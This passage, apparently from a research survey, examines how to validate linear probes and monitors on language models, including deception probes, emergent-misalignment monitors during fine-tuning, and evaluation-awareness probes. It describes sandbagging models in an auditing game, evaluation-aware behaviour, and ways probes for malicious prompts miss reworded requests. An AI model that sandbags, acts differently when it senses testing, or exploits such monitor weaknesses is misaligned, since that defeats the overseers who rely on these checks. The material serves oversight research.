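Subtracting this from the uncertainty without $R$ gives the usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information. It differs from mutual information. For example, an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a simple probe can use only the plain text.

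They then ask what an activation adds to a baseline $B$, such as the word's embedding. The common approach is to train one probe on the activation and another on the baseline, and subtract the scores. This can make a representation look worthless if it contains only what the baseline lacks, such as the part of speech of ambiguous words. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\text{Perf}\big([B;\phi(X)]\big) - \text{Perf}\big([B;\mathbf{0}]\big),$$

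where $\phi(X)$ is the activation, the brackets join two vectors end to end, and a vector of zeros takes the activation's place in the second probe.

They then compared ELMo's layers again. With separate probes, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embedding, and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. So easier access to word identity explained about half of the first layer's advantage, but the second layer still had less usable information about parts of speech, despite its higher selectivity.

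Conditional probing should also be useful for deception probes. A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on answer length could use length as the baseline and check how much the activations add. This works only if the researcher has thought of the confounder and the baseline includes it in a form the probe can use.

### Control tasks for prompts and positions

A control task can use anything that recurs in the data, not just words. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, based one on position in the reasoning. They had models reason step by step, then copied single activations from the reasoning into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each activation by whether the model then answered correctly. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25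 tasks for Llama 3.1 8B. But the model answers correctly more often when the activation comes from early in the reasoning, so the probes could have been estimating position.

One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label. Probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615, so they could read position to some extent. The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. Probes reached only 0.552, so position accounts for little of the original score. The controls also showed that one probe had found no meaningful signal, since its AUROC was 0.524 and its selectivity about zero on a causal judgement task with Qwen 2.5 7B.

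The earlier example of reused prompts with coin-toss labels is also a control task, with prompts in place of words. A score far above chance on it indicates that the split between training and test data is faulty.

### What shuffled labels can detect

Researchers more often run a simpler control: they shuffle the labels among individual examples and retrain the probe. Shuffling breaks every connection between activations and labels, so we expect a held-out AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the activations contain. In the example with reused prompts, shuffling the 1,600 labels individually would give the eight answers to a prompt a mixture of labels. Recognising the prompt would no longer help, and the probe would score at chance despite the faulty split. To detect the fault, the researcher has to shuffle the labels by prompt, keeping the labels for each prompt's answers together.

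*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this principle to tasks where the correct label changes from token to token. The control swaps whole label sequences between inputs, so labels still depend on position as before. On a bracket-matching task, control probes stayed at the 24% accuracy possible from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

Individual shuffling does show how much choosing the best layer raises a probe's score. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correctness in medical question answering with shuffled labels had an average AUROC of 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer reached as high as 0.622 for one model and question style. Real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so choosing the best layer doesn't explain the result, but 0.622 is a better baseline than 0.5 for a best-layer score.

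The shuffled labels don't support that study's conclusion that its probe detects correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states", because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both equally. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) similarly treats a fall to 33% on a three-way task as a sign that its probe depends on meaningful labels. Accuracy would fall the same way after shuffling any labels that the activations predict, meaningful or not. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property.

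*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) interprets its shuffled-label results more cautiously, as a check that activations and labels are associated at all. To control for surface wording, it uses a separate classifier that sees only short character sequences from the text.

### A difference between models passes all of these controls

Suppose a probe separates two models on the same prompts with an AUROC of 1, using only a constant offset $\delta$ that fine-tuning added to one model's activations. For the control task, the researcher gives each prompt a random label, which is the same for both models, and tests on new prompts. The offset is equally common under both labels, so it can't help predict them. The control probe scores 0.5, and the selectivity is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, the most one can expect when the control is at chance. The selectivity would be the same whether $\delta$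 represented dishonesty, an unrelated property or nothing.

This is why the chance-level scores (0.495 to 0.500) that Zolfaghari got with shuffled labels don't rule out a fine-tuning trace. Shuffling the labels of adapters A and B, whose training data had nothing to do with honesty, should also give chance-level scores.

The alternatives to selectivity don't help either:

- Description length would favour the offset, because a probe can learn such a simple regularity from few examples.
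- An untrained network would give identical activations for both classes, since the prompts are the same, so its probe would score at chance and make the trained result look impressive.
- A control function that replaces each activation with a fixed vector for the word would remove the offset and report a large gain.
- Conditional probing with features of the text as the baseline would credit the activations with everything the probe found. If the baseline instead recorded which model produced the activation, it would already determine the label, and the activations could add nothing even if they did represent dishonesty.

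All of these methods test whether the activations make the label easy to predict, or how much the probe had to learn to predict it. A fine-tuning trace does make the label easy to predict. The earlier calculation used invented pass rates of 80% for a real concept and 10% for an artifact, with a control task as a possible example of the control. Those rates might be reasonable if the suspected artifact is memorisation. If it is a fine-tuning trace, both rates are close to 1, so passing the control would leave the probability of a meaningful internal variable at about 0.105.

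The right control therefore depends on the design of the experiment and on the explanation that the researcher wants to exclude.

| Design or claim | Explanation to exclude | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Words, prompts or positions recur in training and test data | The probe recognises the item and recalls its label | One random label per item |
| The researcher reports the best of many layers | Luck in choosing the layer | Shuffled labels, with the same choice of layer repeated |
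| The probe is an MLP | The probe does most of the work | A control task or description length |
| Training taught the model to represent the property | The input already made it easy to predict | The same probe on an untrained network |
| One model reads two kinds of prompt | A known confounder, such as length | Shuffling labels among prompts of equal length, or conditional probing |
| Two models differ in their fine-tuning | The fine-tuning trace | A comparison model trained in the same way without the unwanted content |

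Only the last of these controls requires training another language model, which may be why researchers often run the others instead. Relabelling the existing activations cannot replace it, because the unwanted content and the effects of the training run always occur together in those activations.

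## Matched fine-tunes and held-out models

Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers teaches it the content of those answers, but also changes it in ways that depend on the prompts, the format, the settings and chance. To separate the two effects, a researcher can make a matched fine-tune by training another copy of the base model in the same way and on the same prompts, but with benign answers.

The probe in the earlier example separates a model trained on risky financial advice from its base model. To test what the probe detects, the researcher trains a matched fine-tune on sensible answers to the same questions and runs the original probe on it. If the sensible model scores as high as the risky one, the probe has probably detected training on questions about money. If the sensible model scores like the base model, the probe depends on something that the sensible model lacks.

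The researcher has to reuse the original probe for this test. A new probe trained to tell the two advisers apart would very likely reach an AUROC near 1, regardless of what the advisers had learned from the answers. Zolfaghari's probes did so even for two adapters trained on unrelated data.

### What each comparison rules out

Several other comparison models are useful besides the matched fine-tune.

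| Comparison model | Score we expect if the probe tracks misalignment | What this score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Low | Only that training left no detectable change |
| Fine-tune on unrelated data | Low | The probe detects any fine-tuning at all |
| Matched benign fine-tune | Low | The probe detects the prompts, format or settings |
| Same harmful data, new random seed | High | The probe detects an accident of one training run |

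The fine-tune on unrelated data is an easy test for a probe to pass. Separate runs tend to leave nearly perpendicular traces, so a probe that detects only one run's trace would usually give the other run a low score. It can also give a matched fine-tune a low score for the same reason.

Retraining the misaligned model with a new seed tests whether the probe has found only a trace of the original run. The new seed changes the adapter's random starting weights and the order of the examples, so a probe that relied on that trace should fail to detect the new model. Results from the matched benign model and the reseeded misaligned model are therefore much more convincing together than either result is alone.

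A probe could pass all of these tests by detecting some incidental feature of harmful answers, such as a more confident tone. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching the answers for length and style, and by testing the probe on models trained on harmful data about other subjects.

### Checking that the controls are benign

A matched fine-tune is a good control only if it behaves well. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) checked this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect and trained a control for each of the 104 combinations. For twelve of the datasets, the controls were trained on the same prompts with aligned answers. The researchers measured only behaviour,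 without probes.

Their score compares the rate of misbehaviour before training, $r$, with the rate after it, $r'$, as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta_b = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}.$$

For example, a rise from 10% to 28% gives a score of 0.2. The average score over eight kinds of misbehaviour was 0.233 for the models trained on harmful data and −0.023 for the controls. Training on the same prompts with good answers evidently did not cause the misbehaviour.

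One control, a version of Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, failed with a score of 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is also the only control dataset that does not reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart, so training on code in general may have caused part of the shift. A researcher who used this model as the "aligned" class for a probe would have mislabelled it.

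Some of the other controls were not neutral either. The average deception score was 0.429 for the models trained on harmful data and −0.114 for the controls, so the controls became less deceptive than the base models. A probe that separated the two groups might partly be detecting extra honesty in the controls, which is a reason to compare both groups with the base models too.

Models trained on harmful data also need to be checked for actual misbehaviour. In Qwen3.8-27B, harmful training hardly changed the rate of misbehaviour (from 13.5% to 13.7%), although the adapters were active. Labelling by training data would mark these adapters as misaligned, and a probe could probably separate them from their controls. They would make a useful extra test, since a probe for misalignment should give them low scores despite their training data.

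Coherence can confound a probe's results even when the models are matched. After harmful training, the share of coherent answers from Qwen3-8B fell by 26.5 percentage points, so if the control stayed coherent, a probe might detect incoherence instead of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues trained only one adapter for each combination of model and dataset, and their confidence intervals exclude variation between training runs. They also say in one place that the two adapters in a pair share a seed, and in another that their seeds differ.

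### Why the model is the unit of replication

Thousands of activations from one honest and one dishonest adapter are still a sample of one model per class. Similarly, examining more children in one town with fluoridated water and one without would give a better estimate of the difference in dental health between those towns, but would not show that fluoride caused it. Testing the probe on new prompts shows whether it works on those two models. To find out whether it works on honest and dishonest models in general, the researcher has to test it on adapters it wasn't trained on.

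Suppose, for example, that each adapter adds a constant offset to the activations, which vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. One part of the offset has length 5 and a different random direction for each adapter. Only the misaligned adapters have a second part, which has length $s$ and the same direction in all of them. With thousands of dimensions, the random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the shared part.

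A researcher trains a difference-of-means probe on $k$ matched pairs, using enough prompts to make sampling error negligible. The distance between the classes, in standard deviations, is then about

$$\Delta_{\text{same}} = \sqrt{s^2 + 50/k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_{\text{new}} = \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + 50/k}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{same}}$ is for new prompts on the same adapters and $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is for new adapters. The term $50/k$ comes from the random offsets ($2\times 5^2$, averaged over $k$ pairs). They help the probe separate the adapters it was trained on, but they are useless for new ones. The formula $\text{AUROC}=\Phi(\Delta/\sqrt{2})$ gives these results:

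| Training pairs | Shared offset | AUROC, same adapters | AUROC, new adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 |

The probe does extremely well on the adapters used for training whether or not misaligned models have anything in common, so finding out whether they do requires testing it on new adapters. Training on more pairs produces a better probe, because the random offsets partly cancel and leave the shared one.

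The number of adapters also limits the strength of the statistical evidence. If the training content made no difference, the labels within each matched pair would be interchangeable. A researcher can therefore swap the labels in every possible combination of pairs, repeat the whole analysis each time, holding out whole pairs, and count how often the AUROC is at least as high as the real one. Six pairs allow $2^6 = 64$ labellings. Swapping the labels in all six pairs reverses the probe and leaves the AUROC unchanged, so at least two labellings match the real result, and the p-value cannot be lower than 2/64, or about 0.03. With five pairs, the minimum is about 0.06, and with one pair, the p-value is always 1, regardless of the number of activations.

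### Monitoring fine-tuning with matched runs

The most thorough test of this kind comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They wanted to detect emergent misalignment during training without repeatedly testing the model's behaviour. They first found directions for seven traits in each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. Each direction was the difference between the model's average activations under system prompts that encouraged the trait and under those that discouraged it.

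During fine-tuning, they regularly ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. For each of four base models, they fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%. The monitor is not a purely linear probe, but each of its data points is a checkpoint, meaning a whole model at one stage of training.

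They fitted the monitor on 48 training runs with four datasets and tested it on 36 runs with three others. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. Resampling whole runs instead of checkpoints gave 95% intervals of 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

A monitor that only detects training on certain subjects could also produce these results, so Nghiem and colleagues added a matched experiment. They took a dataset of answers that endorse recklessness in extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious answer to each of the same prompts. They trained all four models on both versions, with three seeds and 1,000 prompts per run, for 24 runs. The models trained on dangerous answers gave misaligned answers to between 7.4% and 26.4% of the test questions, and those trained on safety-conscious answers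 did so for between 0% and 0.46%.

They calculated a p-value of about $10^{-19}$ for this difference in behaviour in Mistral 7B by treating the roughly 200 answers in each condition as independent, although only three training runs produced them. A test that swaps labels within three matched pairs cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/8. The evidence from all four models together is much stronger, because the dangerous run had the higher rate in all 12 pairs, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times.

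Benign training also moved the activations a long way. Along the seven directions, the benign runs moved them 72% as far as the dangerous runs did in Llama 3.1 8B, 65% as far in Qwen 2.5 7B, and about a third as far in the other two models. But the monitor's predicted rates of misalignment for the benign runs were only 21% of those for the dangerous runs in Llama and 39% in Qwen. By the end of training, the monitor had raised an alarm for 10 of the 12 dangerous runs and none of the benign ones.

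Across all checkpoints, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones and gave false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones, but in Qwen it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints. All the missed checkpoints, which were in Qwen and Llama, had true misalignment rates just above the 6% cutoff. A linear version ranked the checkpoints almost perfectly within each model, with AUROCs of at least 0.993, but missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen and flagged every safe one in Mistral. A high AUROC did not guarantee a usable decision threshold. The high AUROCs also partly reflect the difference between early and late training, since the checkpoints of a dangerous run count as safe until misalignment passes 6%.

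This is fairly good evidence for a signal specific to harmful training. Both conditions used the same prompts and settings, so these cannot explain the difference. The style of the sports answers is a less likely explanation than usual, because the researchers had fitted the monitor on other datasets and measured the activations on neutral prompts. The choice of directions also mattered. In the main test, a monitor using seven directions for traits such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using random directions missed 43.9%.

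The signal is still not a single direction for misalignment. In Llama and Gemma 2 9B, training on harmless maths problems moved the activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though less far. An alarm based only on distance along this main direction flagged about 69% of checkpoints from longer training on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset.

The monitor also depended on having been fitted on similar cases. When the researchers fitted it without any of the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints, and when they left out extreme sports as well, it missed 68.0%. It never flagged models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, possibly because it measures change from that point. A variable for misalignment should reflect the model's current state.

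### Probes on publicly shared adapters

Most model organisms come from a single research group and a few datasets. Probing adapters that other people trained for their own purposes is a harder test. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 such adapters from Hugging Face, 121 for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B. They measured whether each adapter had made its model safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories of harmful request. They mainly wanted to train models to describe such changes themselves, but included probes as a baseline.

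The probes used the activations on a question such as "How did your safety behavior change for cyberattacks and malware?" to predict the change. The researchers tried linear probes on single layers and a small neural network on all layers, and kept whichever did best on validation data. They put all the adapters from one owner in the same data split. This was necessary because eleven of the 99 Qwen adapters in the training set have names that differ only in the training step, so they are probably snapshots of one run. Spreading them across splits could inflate the scores, as reused prompts do.

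| Test data | Qwen, probe (%) | Qwen, most common label (%) | Gemma, probe (%) | Gemma, most common label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New categories, same adapters | 64.8 | 43.7 | 64.7 | 45.0 |
| New adapters, same categories | 66.4 | 64.6 | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| New adapters and categories | 45.0 | 48.4 | 47.1 | 51.0 |

On adapters from the training set, the probes were about 20 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label. On new adapters, they were never more than two points better, and often worse. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the probes may benefit from regularities specific to the models they were trained on. An adapter that weakens a model's refusals about fraud probably weakens them about other subjects, so a probe that can identify the adapter can often predict the label for a new category. A control task with one random label per adapter would measure how accurate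 the probes can be just by identifying the adapter.

Accuracy somewhat understates the probes' performance, because always guessing a very common label also gives high accuracy. Macro-F1, a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, was 61.4 for the Qwen probe on new adapters in familiar categories, compared with 29.5 for random guessing, so this probe did find something that new adapters shared. The gap was much smaller for Gemma, at 37.9 compared with 31.6. The test sets contained only 12 Qwen adapters and 9 Gemma adapters, so all these comparisons are rather uncertain.

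### Auditing without a matched model

An outside auditor may have no matched fine-tune. The UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators simulated this situation in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they hid capabilities during a test, and another team had to identify those two. The auditors trained deception probes on each model by instructing it to act as an honest or a dishonest character. The rules prohibited them from comparing the suspect models with each other or working out which original models the suspects came from. Their only reference was a weaker model known to be benign.

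Without a matched model, the auditors had trouble deciding what score was normal. One benign model looked suspicious when they compared it with a baseline of a few harmless conversations. It no longer did after the game, when the researchers used the larger and more varied Alpaca dataset as the baseline.

The opposing team had also trained two of the models to overuse double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options, because it expected these habits to set off the probes. The habits did so in one benign model and one sandbagger. The auditors could see which text was responsible but had no clean way to correct the scores. A matched model with the same habits and no sandbagging would have been a suitable baseline.

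They had more success with a simple validation test. They instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether its deception score rose as its performance fell. The score did not rise in one of the sandbaggers, so they disregarded that model's probe, and later analysis supported the decision.

In the other sandbagger, the probe scores were high across many tasks, but the auditors were unsure what the probes had detected and gave the scores little weight. After the game, the researchers found that the deception scores were significantly lower in the model's original version, and also in the sandbagger itself when a secret password switched the sandbagging off. The auditors could not have made these comparisons during the game because they had no access to the original model or the password.

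## Probes that read the format or wording of the dataset

Using one model for both classes removes the fine-tuning trace, because the weights never change. The researcher then needs two sets of prompts, which usually come from different sources. To train a probe for malicious prompts, for example, they might take harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The two datasets have different authors and differ in phrasing, length and vocabulary. Each of these differences is a confounder, and a probe that relies on any of them will still do well on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

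### Why the score hides the confounder

AUROC can't distinguish a probe for a concept from one that mixes in a confounder, as Klein shows in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026). Let $T$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and define $N$ the same way for the confounder. One probe computes $s_1 = T$ and another computes $s_2 = T + \alpha N$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The second probe scores every positive case at least 1 and every negative case at most $\alpha$, so both probes have an AUROC of 1. However, changing the confounder while keeping the concept fixed changes only the second probe's score.

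A probe can also score well without using the concept at all. If the confounder $N$ is present in 90% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones, a probe that computes only $N$ ranks 81% of positive-negative pairs correctly and ties on 18%, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. If all the positive cases come from one dataset and all the negative cases from another, a probe that tells the two datasets apart has an AUROC of 1.

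Real benchmarks often come close to this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 malicious and benign prompts. Eleven contained only malicious or only benign prompts. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using Llama-3.1-8B's activations and 96.6% using sparse autoencoder features. Linear probes for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test folds. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

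Some of this drop may come from how the AUROC was calculated. A dataset with only one class has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores of probes trained on different data, and their scales may not match. But there was also a gap of 12.5 percentage points on datasets that contain both classes. Fomin also compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset was left out. If a feature's weight fell from 2 to 0.3 without the Enron emails, for example, most of its importance would come from that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets in this way.

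### Malicious-prompt probes on unfamiliar datasets

A probe trained on only two datasets can do much worse on new ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset, using the last token's final-layer activation. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. They recognised only 0% to 43% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two malicious datasets not used in training, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of those in Dolly, a new set of harmless instructions. So when the probes made errors on new datasets, they usually classified malicious prompts as benign.

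These percentages depend on the probe's threshold. As with Tsatsos's probes, a shift in all the scores could cause many errors while leaving the ranking mostly intact, so the results don't contradict Fomin's AUROC of 0.912. Fomin's probes were also trained on many more datasets, which makes it harder to score well by detecting a single template.

Wang and colleagues tested what their probes relied on by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites from two of the datasets, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes also flagged as malicious 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. They evidently relied on both sentence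 structure and vocabulary.

The improvement after paraphrasing is less informative than it looks, because every paraphrase was harmless. A probe that classifies anything without the familiar phrasing as benign would get all of them right, and the results on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that these probes did something like that. Paraphrasing the original malicious prompts would have shown whether the probes could detect harmful content when it was worded differently.

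When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were at least 96.5% accurate on every dataset, so the probe results don't show that the models lack information about harmfulness. The training data gave the probes an easier way to separate the classes. A naive Bayes classifier that saw only how often words and short phrases occurred was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets.

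Later work found better transfer. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested probes on whole datasets held out from a collection of 13. They appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of this instruction. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points over the same probe without the instruction. The gain was larger on some datasets where the original probe was weak, such as HarmBench, where AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

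Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised the AUROC by 3.6 points. Naming the criterion barely changed the AUROC further, though it did help at a threshold that allowed only 1% false alarms. David and Fomin therefore don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. Success on an unseen dataset can't come from recognizing that dataset, but malicious prompts from many sources may still share phrasing that benign prompts lack.

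### Benchmark format and evaluation awareness

Format is a particular problem for probes of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Test results would be misleading if a model noticed tests and behaved better during them, so researchers have looked for signs of evaluation awareness in activations. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used the difference between average activations in testing and deployment contexts as a probe direction. They compared their probes with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

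Test prompts usually have numbered options or a neatly worded problem, while ordinary requests are conversational. To separate format from context, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, constructed all four combinations of format (benchmark or free-form) and context (evaluation or ordinary use). The evaluation prompts in benchmark format came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which are sets of exam and maths questions. The free-form evaluation prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. The ordinary-use prompts were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of chats with an AI assistant, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote some of them in benchmark format.

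The standard probe for Llama-3.1-8B was trained only on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and chat messages. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label.

| Context and format | Source | Standard probe: classified as evaluation (%) | Paired probe: classified as evaluation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
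| Evaluation, free-form | MuTual | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use, free-form | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's results are almost exactly what a detector of benchmark format would produce. Length doesn't explain them, because Devbunova matched the benchmark questions and chat messages by length, leaving 1,076 of each. Formality doesn't explain them either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in an academic tone without changing their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation. The results were nearly the same in every layer tested, from 8 to 31.

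Answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in on some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially hid part of the effect. The probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewrites as evaluation, but the share rose to about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers.

### Whether the paired probe reads the source

The paired probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, although Devbunova concludes that it learned to recognise evaluation. All the prompts for ordinary use came from ShareGPT, and none of the evaluation prompts did. The probe was tested on a random 20% of prompts from the same sources, so a probe that recognised MuTual, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K would have done equally well.

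The 100% score on MuTual makes this explanation more plausible. Each MuTual prompt is a single opening line of dialogue, without the question that would make it a test, and it's hard to see what in such a line would indicate an evaluation. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation. They are also shorter than the others, so the paired probe could be using length as well.

A linear probe can easily group unrelated datasets together. Suppose the four kinds of prompt form four tight clusters in activation space. If their centres do not all lie in one plane, Cover's formula gives $2(1+3+3+1) = 16$ separable labellings, which are all the ways to assign two labels to four clusters. A linear probe could therefore separate MuTual and the benchmarks from both versions of ShareGPT, even if the model represented nothing that MuTual and the benchmarks had in common.

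A researcher could check this with the existing data by training a linear probe on a meaningless grouping that matches neither context nor format. One class would contain the original benchmark questions and the original chat messages, and the other would contain MuTual and the rewritten messages. If the probe learned this grouping as easily as the real labels, the paired probe's accuracy would be no evidence that it had found evaluation awareness. A researcher could also collect free-form evaluation prompts from several sources and hold out one source at a time, as Fomin did.

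The closest existing result is ambiguous. Devbunova applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. We would expect this if the probes detected only the datasets they were trained on. But a good probe for evaluation awareness would give the same result if the model represented the benchmarks' harmful requests as real ones.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes from 16 pairs of short prompts that introduced the other party as a real user or as an AI evaluator. The resulting directions separated real chats in WildChat from questions in MASK, a test of honesty, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models. Because the pairs came from neither dataset, the probes could not have learned to recognise either dataset from them. But WildChat and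 MASK still differ in style, and a direction that overlaps with any of their differences will separate them to some extent.

The probes' scores were also only weakly related to what the models wrote. Another model rated how clearly each answer to 1,000 MASK prompts mentioned a test. The probes' scores never had a correlation above 0.19 with these ratings, and in four of the six models the best layer did no better than random directions. This is weak evidence against the probes, because at least 93.9% of each model's answers received the lowest rating, which left very little variation to predict.

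### Balancing a confounder in the training data

Devbunova's paired training is a factorial design, which combines every value of the concept with every value of the confounder. Klein tested how well this works when the confounder is known, using two models and four pairs of concept and confounder, such as occupation and gender in short biographies. In the correlated training data, the confounder agreed with the concept 90% of the time, so about 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. In the balanced data, it agreed 50% of the time.

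Klein then edited the test texts to change only the confounder and measured how far the probe's score moved. A shift of 1 means the edit moved the score by as much as the average score difference between the two classes. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with correlated training data and includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

| Concept | Confounder | Best AUROC | Effect of changing only the confounder |
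|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.966 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.992 | 0.03–0.12 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.993 | 0.11–0.22 |

So two probes for occupation could have nearly the same AUROC even though gender affected one more than four times as much as the other. With balanced training data, the average effect of the edits almost disappeared for three of the four pairs. It remained as high as 0.28 for some probes of service, because the models' directions for opinions of food and of service overlap (their cosine was between 0.65 and 0.83 in the two models). Balancing removes the correlation between the confounder and the label in the training data, but it doesn't remove overlap in the model's representations.

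Negation is more common in negative reviews, whereas people write in the first person about equally often in positive and negative ones. Yet when Klein correlated each with the label to the same degree, the probes relied more on first-person wording than on negation. A probe can therefore rely on a confounder that has no natural connection to the concept, as long as the confounder is correlated with the label in the dataset.

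When balanced data is unavailable, a researcher can choose among existing probes by their AUROC on conflicting cases, such as female surgeons and male nurses. For occupation probes, this lowered the effect of gender from 0.22 to 0.13 and reduced AUROC by only 0.001. When Klein added probes with the gender-associated directions removed, the effect fell to 0.03. Both methods require labels for the confounder, so they can't correct for a confounder that nobody has identified.

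Visualisation sometimes reveals an unexpected confounder in image models. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, whose probes kept most of their above-chance accuracy when trained without any examples of the object, also generated images that maximised the probes' scores. The image for the car probe contained road and vegetation, which largely disappeared after the researchers subtracted the direction of the second probe, which was trained on pictures without cars. Several probes for buildings responded to the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

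### Thirty-six framings of one contrast

Even if the task text is identical in both classes, the researcher has to choose the words that distinguish them. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) tested how much this choice matters for evaluation awareness. Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe ordinary deployment, placed the same tasks after each, and built probe directions from all 36 combinations.

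The score, which earlier studies had also used, was $\max_\ell |\text{AUROC}_\ell - 0.5|$, the largest departure from chance in any layer $\ell$. A score of 0.19 therefore means an AUROC of 0.69 or 0.31 at that layer. The following results, for four sizes of Qwen2.5, all use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial under live human supervision, so only the deployment framing differs.

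| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A production service | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher might conclude that larger models are more aware of evaluation if they used only the agent framing, or less aware if they used only the private chat. Across all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two published studies had found opposite trends, and both of their correlations are within the range Noël obtained.

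A correlation over four models could easily arise by chance, and the −0.82 comes almost entirely from the smallest model. But when Noël split the test items in half and recalculated the trends for each half, the two sets of trends had a correlation of 0.78 across the 36 combinations, so the trends are mostly reproducible effects of the framing on these particular models.

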